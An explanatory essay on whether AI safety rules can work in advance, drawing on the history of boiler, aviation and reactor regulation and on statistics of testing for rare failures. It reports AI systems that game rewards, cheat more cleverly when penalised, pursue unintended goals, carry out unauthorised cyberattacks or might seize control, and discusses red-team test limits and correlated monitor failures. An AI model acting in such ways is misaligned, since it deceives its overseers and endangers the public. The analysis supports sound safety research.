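# Can rules for AI development be written in advance when no iterative testing is possible?

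## The question and the terms it needs

Safety regulation is the set of rules governments use to try to keep dangerous products and activities from harming people. Most of it grew out of accidents. Something failed, investigators worked out why, and lawmakers or engineers changed the rules. Governments are now beginning to write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), partly because future systems could do irreversible harm. An accident of that kind might leave no lawmakers to learn from it.

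Steam boilers followed the ordinary course. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells their history in an essay in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). High-pressure engines spread after James Watt's patent expired in 1800, and their boilers often exploded. The US Commissioner of Patents reported 233 steamboat explosions and 2,562 deaths between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, under which inspectors tested every boiler once a year at one and a half times its working pressure. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) estimate that explosions on the western rivers averaged about 0.008 per million person-miles in the five years up to 1852 and about 0.002 in the eight years after. They stress that travel had already been getting safer for decades, but they still find that the 1852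 law had a marked effect and the 1838 law had none.

Rules for boilers on land came only after a separate disaster. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code in 1915, as ASME's *Engineering History* recounts. The code grew from 114 small pages in its first edition to more than 16,000 large ones in the 2001 edition, according to ASME, whose volunteers still revise it.

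Writing the boiler code this way was slow and deadly, but it worked because after every explosion people could examine the wreck and complain to a legislature. Engineers could also cause explosions on purpose. In the 1830s, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry. The institute's experiments disproved several popular theories, including one that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded.

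Suppose the thing that fails is an AI system that could permanently take control away from people. This would be an *untestable failure*, one that people can neither produce as a test nor survive, so they cannot learn from a first instance and revise the rules. The question is whether a rule that applies before any harm has occurred can reliably stop developers from building a misaligned system with critical capability. A *misaligned system* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Critical capability* is the level of ability at which a system could cause an irreversible catastrophe if it tried. Both conditions matter. A misaligned system without critical capability is a nuisance and sometimes dangerous, but people can switch it off and study it. The question covers building systems as well as selling them, because developers use their strongest systems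 internally before anyone outside sees them.

### How a system comes to have goals nobody chose

A company can build an AI system without knowing what goals it will pursue, because developers train modern AI instead of writing out instructions they can reread, as programmers do with conventional software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the process. Developers start with a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In "pre-training", they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In "post-training", developers reward outputs they like and penalise outputs they dislike, and the algorithm adjusts the weights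 again.

Training produces a list of billions or trillions of numbers. The developers chose the examples, rewards and algorithm used to produce the numbers, but not the numbers themselves, and the list contains no explicit statement of a goal. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out from the numbers why the network behaves as it does. Bengio and colleagues judge the field's methods unreliable so far, because the network spreads what it has learned across many units and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output.

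Unintended goals can enter in at least two ways. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is fine. Another team trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both failures were harmless, but the agent had looked perfectly trained until that test, and a rule-maker would have to worry about failures that nobody thinks to test for.

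Developers can penalise bad behaviour when they see it, but Paul Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that penalties sometimes lead models to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and cheat to get them. He thinks developers cannot yet count on any of the proposed remedies.

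Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for people to lose control of an AI system: the system has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them against human control, and someone has deployed it where it has the opportunity. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the abilities, or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. Readers can ask what a rule could do without taking a side, as long as they think the possibility is serious enough that someone will try to write one.

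### What counts as a rule

"Regulation" covers several instruments that differ in how binding they are. A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes, like the steamboat act of 1852. An *agency rule* comes from a government body that a statute has empowered to fill in details, and it binds people as a statute does. A *standard* is a technical document that experts draw up, often in a private association. It is voluntary until a law or a contract makes it compulsory. For example, 49 American states and all Canadian provinces have written parts of the boiler code into law. *Guidance* is official advice on how to behave or comply, and a firm can usually disregard it without breaking the law.

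American AI policy currently combines state laws with voluntary federal arrangements. Jonathan Tam's *United States*, an overview for companies, lists a California statute, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. A New York act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Bills in Congress would go further by requiring tests before release and creating powers to suspend dangerous systems, but none has passed. The federal arrangements are not rules in any of these senses, because companies join them voluntarily.

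A second distinction concerns timing. An *ex ante rule* applies before harm occurs, such as a ban on sailing without a boiler inspection. An *ex post rule* applies afterwards, typically by making someone pay. The 1838 steamboat act contained both. Owners had to submit to inspections, and if a boiler still exploded, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could rebut it. According to Langlois and colleagues, few victims sued, partly because the typical owner had too little money to be worth suing. Ex post rules can prevent harm, since people who expect to pay take more care. But they depend on a court, a claimant and a solvent defendant still existing after the harm, so this report starts with ex ante rules.

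### What "reliably" can mean

People who argue about whether a safety rule "works" are often arguing about different things, and the boiler story has an example of each.

A rule may fail to specify the right conduct. In 1838, Congress ordered inspections twice a year but gave the inspectors no criteria, so many inspections were perfunctory. A visual check was close to useless anyway without a pressure test.

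A rule can also fail even though everyone complies, because the conduct it requires does not secure safety. Engineers had early on fitted boilers with safety valves and with lead plugs meant to melt when the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, and one reason given in Leveson's essay (IEEE PSES) is that engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler. If a legislature had made those plugs compulsory in 1820, full compliance would not have solved the problem.

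People may also disobey the rules. Operators could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices, and many were also poorly trained. Congress tried to prevent such overrides in 1852 by requiring that one safety valve be kept in a locked case.

A rule for AI can meet some of these three requirements and fail others. A duty to write a safety plan is easy to state and obey, but may achieve very little. A worldwide halt to the training of larger models would achieve a good deal if everyone obeyed, but it is doubtful that everyone would. The middle requirement, that a rule would work if obeyed, is the hardest to judge because it depends on science that does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, though engineers in mature safety-critical industries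 often must give such assurances about their own systems.

The question also depends on how reliable a rule must be. The 1852 act was a great success even though boats kept exploding, but the standard is much stricter when a single failure is final. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers would otherwise build 100 misaligned systems with critical capability, and that a rule has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one. The probability that it stops all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A success rate that would be excellent for boiler inspection therefore makes at least one failure more likely than not in this example. The real numbers are unknown, and the chances are surely not independent.

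### Bostrom's argument against learning from errors

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the classic explanation of why the ordinary method fails. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. One of his examples is a "badly programmed superintelligence", a machine far cleverer than people to which its makers have mistakenly given a destructive goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the matter of the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

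His reasoning goes as follows. Human habits and institutions for handling danger developed through trial and error, with disasters that came again and again: epidemics, wars, earthquakes, industrial accidents. Terrible as these were for the victims, humanity as a whole survived every one and could adjust. An existential disaster allows no adjustment. So the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn, is in his word "unworkable". Societies must foresee new dangers and act decisively before any demonstration, at a price in money and perhaps in moral principle. Waiting for the demonstration is no option, he adds later in the paper, because it might itself be the end. (The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had a name for allowing only what nobody expects to do harm, "trial without error", and he did not mean it as praise.)

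The core of Bostrom's argument is hard to dispute if the disaster is terminal, because no one would survive to revise the rules. But people might still learn from smaller disasters of the same kind. Bostrom notes in a footnote that smaller meteor impacts help scientists estimate the risk from one that would destroy the species, though he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. People strongly disagree about whether the misbehaviour of weaker AI systems is such a precedent, and those who hold that alignment must succeed on the first attempt think it mostly is not.

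The other gap is that we can need foresight without having it. Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the 1945 atomic bomb test, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could test this on a small scale either, but physicists had a theory they could use to calculate the answer, and the fear proved groundless. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what goals a given course of training will produce in an AI.

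### Three answers, and where AI stands

The question is pressing as of December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the most advanced models solve complex, multi-step problems on their own, write code for internal use and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The accord that the heads of the leading companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that the models of Anthropic, one of those companies, are improving at about twice their earlier pace, and quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". In February Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but by November Christiano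 thought that AI systems might try to overthrow a government, and might succeed, as early as 2027.

One possible answer is no, because lawmakers would have to prescribe conduct that secures safety when even the engineers do not know what that conduct is. Bostrom gives another reason for pessimism. He thinks it is probably impossible to prevent a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. He still wanted governments to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. In 2002 he even counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, since it might help against the other dangers.

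A more hopeful answer is that rules can work if lawmakers learn from smaller failures along the way. Winter and Bullock (2026) defend a version of this in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now but quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they would need to respond later. They urge haste because such capacity takes years to build, and a government that waits for the dangerous systems to appear will have started too late. The plan works only if smaller failures come first, resemble the large one closely enough to teach lawmakers something, and leave time to respond, as was the case for boiler-makers for a century.

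The remaining answer is that rules can be written in advance only if they prohibit the technology. The campaigner Andrea Miotti argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should forbid superintelligence now, "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A ban has an advantage over every other rule because lawmakers can write it without knowing how to build a safe system. They still need to know what to forbid, and everyone has to obey. Long before the present race began, Bostrom wrote that leaky enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that with some technologies "even a single breach could be terminal".

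## How regulation normally learns from failures

Civil aviation became safe largely by studying its own failures, and it studies them more thoroughly than the boiler-makers did. When something fails, somebody reports it, investigators look for the cause, and then the regulator changes a rule or the manufacturer changes a design. Aircraft keep flying, and the next years of service show whether the change worked. New failures start the process again.

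### One accident and the rules that followed

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost 18 feet of its cabin roof just after reaching 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft to her death, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots landed on Maui soon afterwards.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *Boeing 737-200* lists warnings going back to 1970. Boeing had joined the fuselage panels of its early 737s by overlapping their edges, gluing them together and adding three rows of rivets. The glue had to carry the load when air pressure stretched the cabin, but it often bonded badly, and damp got in and corroded the metal. When airlines reported the corrosion, Boeing advised them to seal the joints, which helped only partly. In 1972 Boeing gave new aircraft a stronger joint, but the first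 291, including Aloha's (number 152), kept the old one.

By 1987 airlines had also found fatigue cracks, which grow as metal repeatedly stretches and relaxes, and Boeing urged them to inspect joints in several positions. The FAA made inspections compulsory for only one pair of joints, and the roof tore along a different one. An FAA employee later testified that, according to the agency's statistics, that pair was the most likely to crack, and that the agency had also considered how much work a wider order would involve.

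Some warnings never reached the regulator. Boeing had examined Aloha's maintenance and found its most-flown 737s in poor condition, but it discussed the findings only with the airline. A passenger boarding on the day of the accident saw a crack in the fuselage near the door and told nobody until afterward. In 1981 another 737 with heavy corrosion had broken up over Taiwan, an accident that Flight Safety Australia's *Aloha 243* describes as a precursor.

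The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA and can recommend rules but cannot make them, investigated the accident. It helped greatly that most of the aircraft had reached a runway, where staff could examine it. They worked out that once the glue had failed, the rivets carried the load, and tiny cracks started at many neighbouring rivet holes. Boeing had prepared for one long crack, and expected straps inside the skin to turn it aside so that a small flap would open and let the air escape gently. Tests and years of service seemed to confirm this. But a row of short cracks could join up suddenly and run straight past the straps. Because engineers had expected any rupture to be small and obvious, they had left this part of the skin out of a special inspection programme for ageing aircraft.

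The investigators also found that Aloha scheduled maintenance by flight hours, although a fuselage wears mainly with the number of flights, since each one pressurizes the cabin once. Aloha gave its aircraft a heavy check every 15,000 flight hours, more often than the 20,000 that Boeing recommended. But the accident aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes per flight and about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed. Flight hours were a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the one that matters, and on such short flights they were a poor measure of wear.

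After 13 months the board voted 4–1 to name the airline's maintenance as the probable cause, with laxity at the FAA and Boeing contributing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*. The sociologist John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) puts more weight on the engineering. Engineers had good reason to believe, wrongly, that no crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches, the length the design could tolerate, between two inspections. Downer calls such cases "epistemic accidents" and contrasts them with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults coincide, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Engineers can learn little from a normal accident, because the same coincidence will probably never recur, but they can learn a lot from an epistemic accident, because the mistaken belief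 will go on causing accidents until someone corrects it.

Downer's reading is somewhat generous to the people involved. Boeing had recommended inspecting the joint that tore, and investigators found cracks in another joint that a proper inspection would have caught. But he is right that hardly anyone expected the whole roof to tear off, and the industry had to learn that it could.

The rules then changed in stages. The FAA issued new directives within the year. In 1989 it ordered airlines to make major repairs to older Boeings instead of just inspecting them. The agency called this a "fundamental change" in its philosophy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *FAA Orders Major Repairs for Nation's Older Airliners*. Airlines had four years to comply, at an estimated cost of $142 million for the first 115 aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Later the FAA required manufacturers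 to run full-scale fatigue tests on new designs, and in 2002 it made airlines replace parts of the old joints. The final rule on widespread fatigue did not take effect until January 2011. It gave manufacturers up to five years to draw up inspection programmes and airlines up to six more to carry them out, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Crackdown on Fatigue*, so the last deadlines fell more than 33 years after the accident.

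Within months of the 2011 rule taking effect, a five-foot gash opened in the roof of a Southwest Airlines 737 that was only 15 years old. AVweb's *FAA: Aging Aircraft Policy Under Review* reports that the agency ordered immediate inspections of early 737s and decided that fatigue inspections needed a more aggressive schedule. The gash hardly counts against the rule, since nobody had yet had to comply with it, but it does show how the last step works, in which a fault the schedule had not allowed for appears in service and the process starts again.

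### Why airliners are reliable

Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that the FAA could not have avoided all this with better calculations. Before a new airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show that each system whose failure could bring the plane down will fail, on average, less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test anything for that long, so engineers test the components and combine the results. If a component has a 0.0001 chance of failing during some period, the chance that two of them working side by side both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million.

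The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and often they are not. A flock of birds can hit both engines, and one engine can explode and damage the rest of the aircraft. The component tests also have problems. Technicians test engines by firing freshly killed birds into them from a cannon, and experts have argued for years about the right species, number and speed. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. A test has to resemble the real world in every way that matters, but nobody has a complete list of what those ways are.

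*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer 2019) describes a more alarming example. In the 1990s a German company modified a common soil bacterium to turn crop waste into alcohol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put the bacterium into living soil with wheat growing in it, the wheat died within two weeks. People still dispute how close this came to a disaster. The lead researcher withdrew her claim that the agency had approved field trials, and she conceded that her fears of worldwide crop loss went beyond what she had observed. But tests in sterile soil could not have revealed the danger, however carefully the agency ran them.

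The more reliable a system must be, the harder it is to show in advance that it will be. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* (2024), describes a "march of nines". To get from 99.99 percent reliability to 99.999 percent, engineers have to deal with events ten times rarer, and each further nine makes it more likely that something nobody thought of will invalidate the calculation. By this reasoning, nobody should be able to say in advance that an airliner will meet the billion-hour standard. Paradoxically, airliners do seem to meet it.

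Downer argues that the FAA does not really rely on the calculations. It looks at how earlier aircraft performed, checks that the new one differs only a little, and assumes that it will do about as well. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airframe for almost seventy years. They waited decades to adopt electronic flight controls and composite materials, while air forces tried them and took the risks. The industry also studies each failure in great detail. After De Havilland's Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of the rectangular windows. Pressure tests had missed the problem, and airliners have had oval windows ever since.

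Lessons also come from *near misses*, events that did little or no harm but could have done much more. The researcher Carl Macrae studied how investigators at five large airlines and two safety agencies learn from them. *Book Review* (2017), in the LSE Review of Books, calls the industry's dedication to examining its own failures unparalleled.

Downer cites Concorde as evidence that the skill does not carry over to a new design. Concorde flew more than twice as fast as any airliner now in service, which required a new wing shape, special alloys and unorthodox landing gear. Fourteen entered service and made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, with one fatal crash, in 2000. By Downer's count, 737s made about 232 million flights in the same period. At Concorde's rate, they would have had 4,640 fatal crashes. One crash is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but that uncertainty helps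 Downer's case. Concorde had no fatal crashes until the summer of 2000, but it had flown so little that this was almost no evidence of how safe it was.

Downer has since developed the argument in a book, *Rational Accidents* (2024), named after his newer term for failures that come from reasonable but mistaken beliefs. He thinks regulators could never fully write down the habits that made airliners safe, which would make aviation's success hard to reproduce by statute. For example, they can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but they cannot define exactly what a light modification is. Safety depended heavily on managers at Boeing who accepted expensive caution they could not justify in numbers. Downer suspects this culture has decayed. He cites the 737 MAX crashes and the panel that blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, apparently because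 someone had left out the bolts.

### Why reactors are different

On paper, regulators assess nuclear reactors in much the same way, by testing components and multiplying the results. Downer argues that here they really do depend on the calculation, because they have so little service experience. The world had roughly 400 commercial reactors in 2011. If all of them had run for 60 years without an accident, they would have accumulated 24,000 reactor-years, or about 210 million hours. Downer estimates that even a flawless record since the start of the nuclear age would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that the American regulator requires.

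The reactors also differ from one another. Some are cooled by pressurized water, some by boiling water and others by gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt plants to local earthquake and flood risks. After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts elsewhere pointed out that their own reactors were of a different design. Downer replies that if accidents at other reactors are irrelevant to a plant's safety, then so are the years in which other reactors had no accident.

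*Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) examines the AP1000, a reactor that Westinghouse designed to cool itself in an emergency with water from a tank in the roof. Westinghouse calculated that one such reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 2.4 million years. Downer cites an estimate that reactors have historically had one serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years, a rate 800 times higher. The new design may well be safer than older ones, but the cooling system that is supposed to make it safer is also the part with the least operating experience.

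Given these figures, nobody can confirm the claimed reliability. Downer goes further and argues that reactors are probably less reliable than airliners, since engineers need the same knowledge to predict failures as to prevent them. That seems less certain to methodical engineers, who can add wide margins and strong containment buildings to protect against causes they have not identified. Downer wants governments to plan for meltdowns by improving evacuation plans and putting fewer reactors on one site. This is sensible for reactors, but it works only if people can still carry out the plan after a failure.

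### What the loop needs

The history of the 737 suggests five conditions for learning from failures. Many similar units must be in use. Boeing, for example, first learned of the weak joints from corrosion in aircraft already in service, long before the roof of the Aloha aircraft tore. Society has to survive the failures, even if people die in them. Investigators must be able to find the cause. Designs have to stay stable long enough for the lesson to apply to the next aircraft, and rule-makers need time to act on it. Downer's list has service experience, stable designs and the habit of learning from failures. He had little reason to add survival or time, because aviation has always had both.

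The table compares airliners and reactors with frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models at any given time.

| Condition | Airliners | Reactors | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar units | Thousands of near-identical aircraft | About 400 in 2011, of varied design | Few distinct models, but many identical copies of each |
| Failures that society survives | Yes | Yes so far, at great cost | Yes so far, but not an untestable failure |
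| Causes that investigators can find | Usually | Often | Often not, though they can rerun the model |
| Stable designs | One basic airframe for almost 70 years | Several types and generations | New weights with every new model |
| Time to revise rules | Decades | Decades | Perhaps months between models |

AI meets the first condition better than one might expect. Millions of people can use a new model within weeks, so it may accumulate more use in a month than an airliner does in years. But all copies of the model have the same weights and therefore the same faults. The most heavily used 737s cracked first, which gave the owners of the others some warning. If a model behaves badly only in some rare situation, no copy will show a sign of it until that situation arises, and then any copy that encounters it will behave badly.

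Investigators of AI failures also have one advantage over the NTSB, which could not repeat Aloha Flight 243. They can rerun the same model many times, either on the same input or with one detail changed. This helps them find out when a model misbehaves, but the cause is harder to identify because methods for tracing behaviour back to the weights are still unreliable.

The last two conditions seem the hardest for AI to meet. Some lessons surely carry over from one model to the next, because developers build successive models along similar lines, as Boeing did with successive 737s. How far this holds for dangerous behaviour is a separate question. But developers train a new set of weights for each major model, and nobody checks it part by part against the old set, as the FAA can with a modified wing. Even an effective rule would come too late if it took as long as the FAA's final rule on fatigue,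 which came about 22 years after the Aloha accident. AI developers may go through dozens of models in that time.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

If the loop works so badly for a technology, one response is to forbid anything not first shown to be harmless. Aaron Wildavsky called this "trial without error" and spent years arguing against it. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) objects that people who must know how something will turn out before they do it can never do anything new. He says the steam engine would never have passed such a test, and the many deaths on early steamboats support his point.

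He set out the full theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means preventing harm beforehand, usually through central regulation. Resilience means coping with trouble after it appears and learning from it, usually through many small, decentralised trials. Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, explains that its argument rests on three principles. First, nobody can be certain of the consequences of an action. Second, the same things bring both safety and harm, so a society that blocks a new technology to avoid its dangers also gives up any safety it would have brought. Third, a system stays safe only if its parts take risks, because otherwise it cannot adapt to new dangers.

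Trial without error therefore sacrifices some safety as well as money. Wildavsky reasons in the letter that fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more existing errors go uncorrected. Trying to prove that something will do no harm is also very expensive, because investigators must rule out an endless series of hypothetical dangers. This uses up money and attention needed to respond to unexpected dangers, and a society that has put everything into prevention may be helpless when one arrives.

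Short accepts much of this but thinks Wildavsky overreaches. Wildavsky argued that because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive, the new things must do more good than harm. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often because governments were monitoring public health. Some of the improvement that Wildavsky credits to trial and error may therefore be due to anticipation. Short also objects that the theory adds up benefits and harms across society but says little about how they are distributed, since the people harmed by a trial may not be the ones who gain from it.

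Wildavsky never rejected anticipation altogether. According to the publisher's summary of his *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In the 1979 letter, he favored guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience. The clearest exception is in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, where Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) discuss presidents who try to head off every problem. They imagine a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, they write, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

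An untestable AI failure would be a difficulty of this kind. Trial and error exposes society to small dangers so that it can avoid large ones, so it makes no sense when the trial itself is the large danger. The principle about parts and wholes also fails here, because a part can take risks on behalf of the whole only if the whole outlives it. Wildavsky's theory therefore does not support learning about untestable failures by trial and error, though it still supports trial and error for most of what AI does. People can survive and correct bad advice, buggy code and even serious frauds, and a regulator who applied trial without error to all of these would cause the losses that Wildavsky describes.

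Wildavsky's defenders can reasonably reply that almost any technology might conceivably lead to ruin, so if a bare possibility were enough to justify anticipation, the exception would apply to almost everything. Someone has to show that the danger is real. The book's second test is much harder to pass. According to Short, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. For a misaligned system with critical capability, they can do neither with any confidence. The potential harm is large enough to call for anticipation, but people probably don't know enough to do it well.

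Wildavsky wrote in 1979 that people anticipate risks from either experience or theory, and that "if experience is unsafe, only theory is left". The theory is thin for AI, so a great deal depends on what people can learn from tests that are safe to run.

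## How little testing can show about rare failures

In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers of aircraft and reactor software studied whether testing could show that a system is safe enough. They found that the number of trials needed becomes impractical well before the failure probability is low enough. A law requiring AI developers to test a system until they have shown that it is safe enough could face the same problem, even though the tests would not need to cause a catastrophe. A developer could place the system in a sealed-off copy of a company network, give it an opening to take control of something, and count every attempt as a failure. Lawmakers would choose an acceptable failure probability, and statisticians could work out how many trials without a failure would support it.

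### What a clean run of trials proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials p could still be high, but then the clean run would have been a strange piece of luck. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which that luck had a probability of 5 percent:

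(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

The tester can then claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3/n. This means that a system with a failure probability above that bound would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. The chance that this particular system is good is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how many bad systems developers bring to the test.

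Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million trials without a failure. By the exact formula, three trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 percent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that prompts that looked safe after a few tries often produced occasional failures when researchers repeated them many times.

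Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the bound to the sets of harmful requests that developers use to test their models. If a model refuses all 520 requests in one well-known set, the result shows only that its failure rate on such requests is below about 0.57 percent. Kaur examined eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

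The number of failures also depends on how much a system is used. At one failure in a million tasks, a model that carried out 100 million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day. If the failure must never happen, what matters is the chance of getting through all N future uses without one, which is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of failure on each use. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that this chance is at least 95 percent needs about 58 trials without a failure for every future use, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.

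"Test until safe" also has a loophole. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 trials on average, and the law demands 3,000 clean ones. The system has about a 5 percent chance of passing. But a developer whose system fails will change something and try again, and even if the changes achieve nothing, the system will pass after about twenty attempts on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. It estimates how likely the next run is to reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen, with an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. The bound holds if testers draw tasks at random from the same mix that users will later bring, or from one that differs in a known way, and if somebody can recognise a failure on seeing one.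 The method is a real advance for ordinary faults in coding agents, where Li and colleagues tried it. But it assumes that a developer can fix or plan for a kind of failure once it has turned up, which is not true of an untestable failure.

Better tests could reduce the number of trials. Kaur points out that a test is informative if dangerous models fail it much more often than safe ones do. If a procedure draws out harm from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, one attempt that finds no harm would provide as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts in an ordinary test for a one-in-a-thousand failure. Kaur made up these percentages as an illustration. Measuring the real ones would require a supply of dangerous models, and nobody has one for systems with critical capability.

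Extrapolation also greatly reduces the number of trials needed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to draw out a bad answer, then projects from a small set of queries to the far larger number a model receives in use. This works only if the test queries resemble the later ones and the trend continues.

### A million years on test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight-control programs at NASA. They assumed that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^-9, or one in a billion. A program at that limit fails on average once in 10^10 hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years. Budgets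 would rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure is also too few for a decent estimate, so the tests would have to run even longer.

AI developers have one advantage, which is that they can easily copy a model and test the copies in parallel. A million copies would complete 10^10 hours of testing in about 14 months. But the test would need a million realistic situations at a time and a reliable way to judge what each copy did, and the developer would probably have moved on to another model by the time it finished.

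In practice, programmers fix each bug they find, so Butler and Finelli also checked whether this reduces the testing needed. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In program A1, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after programmers had removed the first bug and 0.0008 after they had removed the sixth. Each later fix cut the chance of failure to roughly a quarter of what it had been.

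A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 during a ten-hour flight, so the target of 10^-9 per flight becomes about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. If the line continues, programmers reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug appears only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the line holds for more than eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

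They did find an exception. If a system acts only once a month, and engineers can test each action in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to meet the same target. This is somewhat encouraging for simple safeguards that rarely have to act, but it helps little with an AI system that works all day on long tasks.

Redundancy is the other classic solution, but for programs, as for aircraft parts, it depends on failures being independent. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12, so a majority vote would be almost perfect. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment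 could confirm the assumption for very reliable programs. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence predicted, engineers could test for a century and probably not see one. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of an AI system and its AI monitor to estimate how often both will fail has the same problem, especially if the two were trained in similar ways.

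### Why other evidence does not close the gap

Engineers know more about a product than its test record, and this knowledge ought to count for something. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, tried to work out how much. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence comes in. For an assessor who starts out ignorant, the chance that a program will run for another t hours after t0 hours without failure is

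t0 / (t0 + t)

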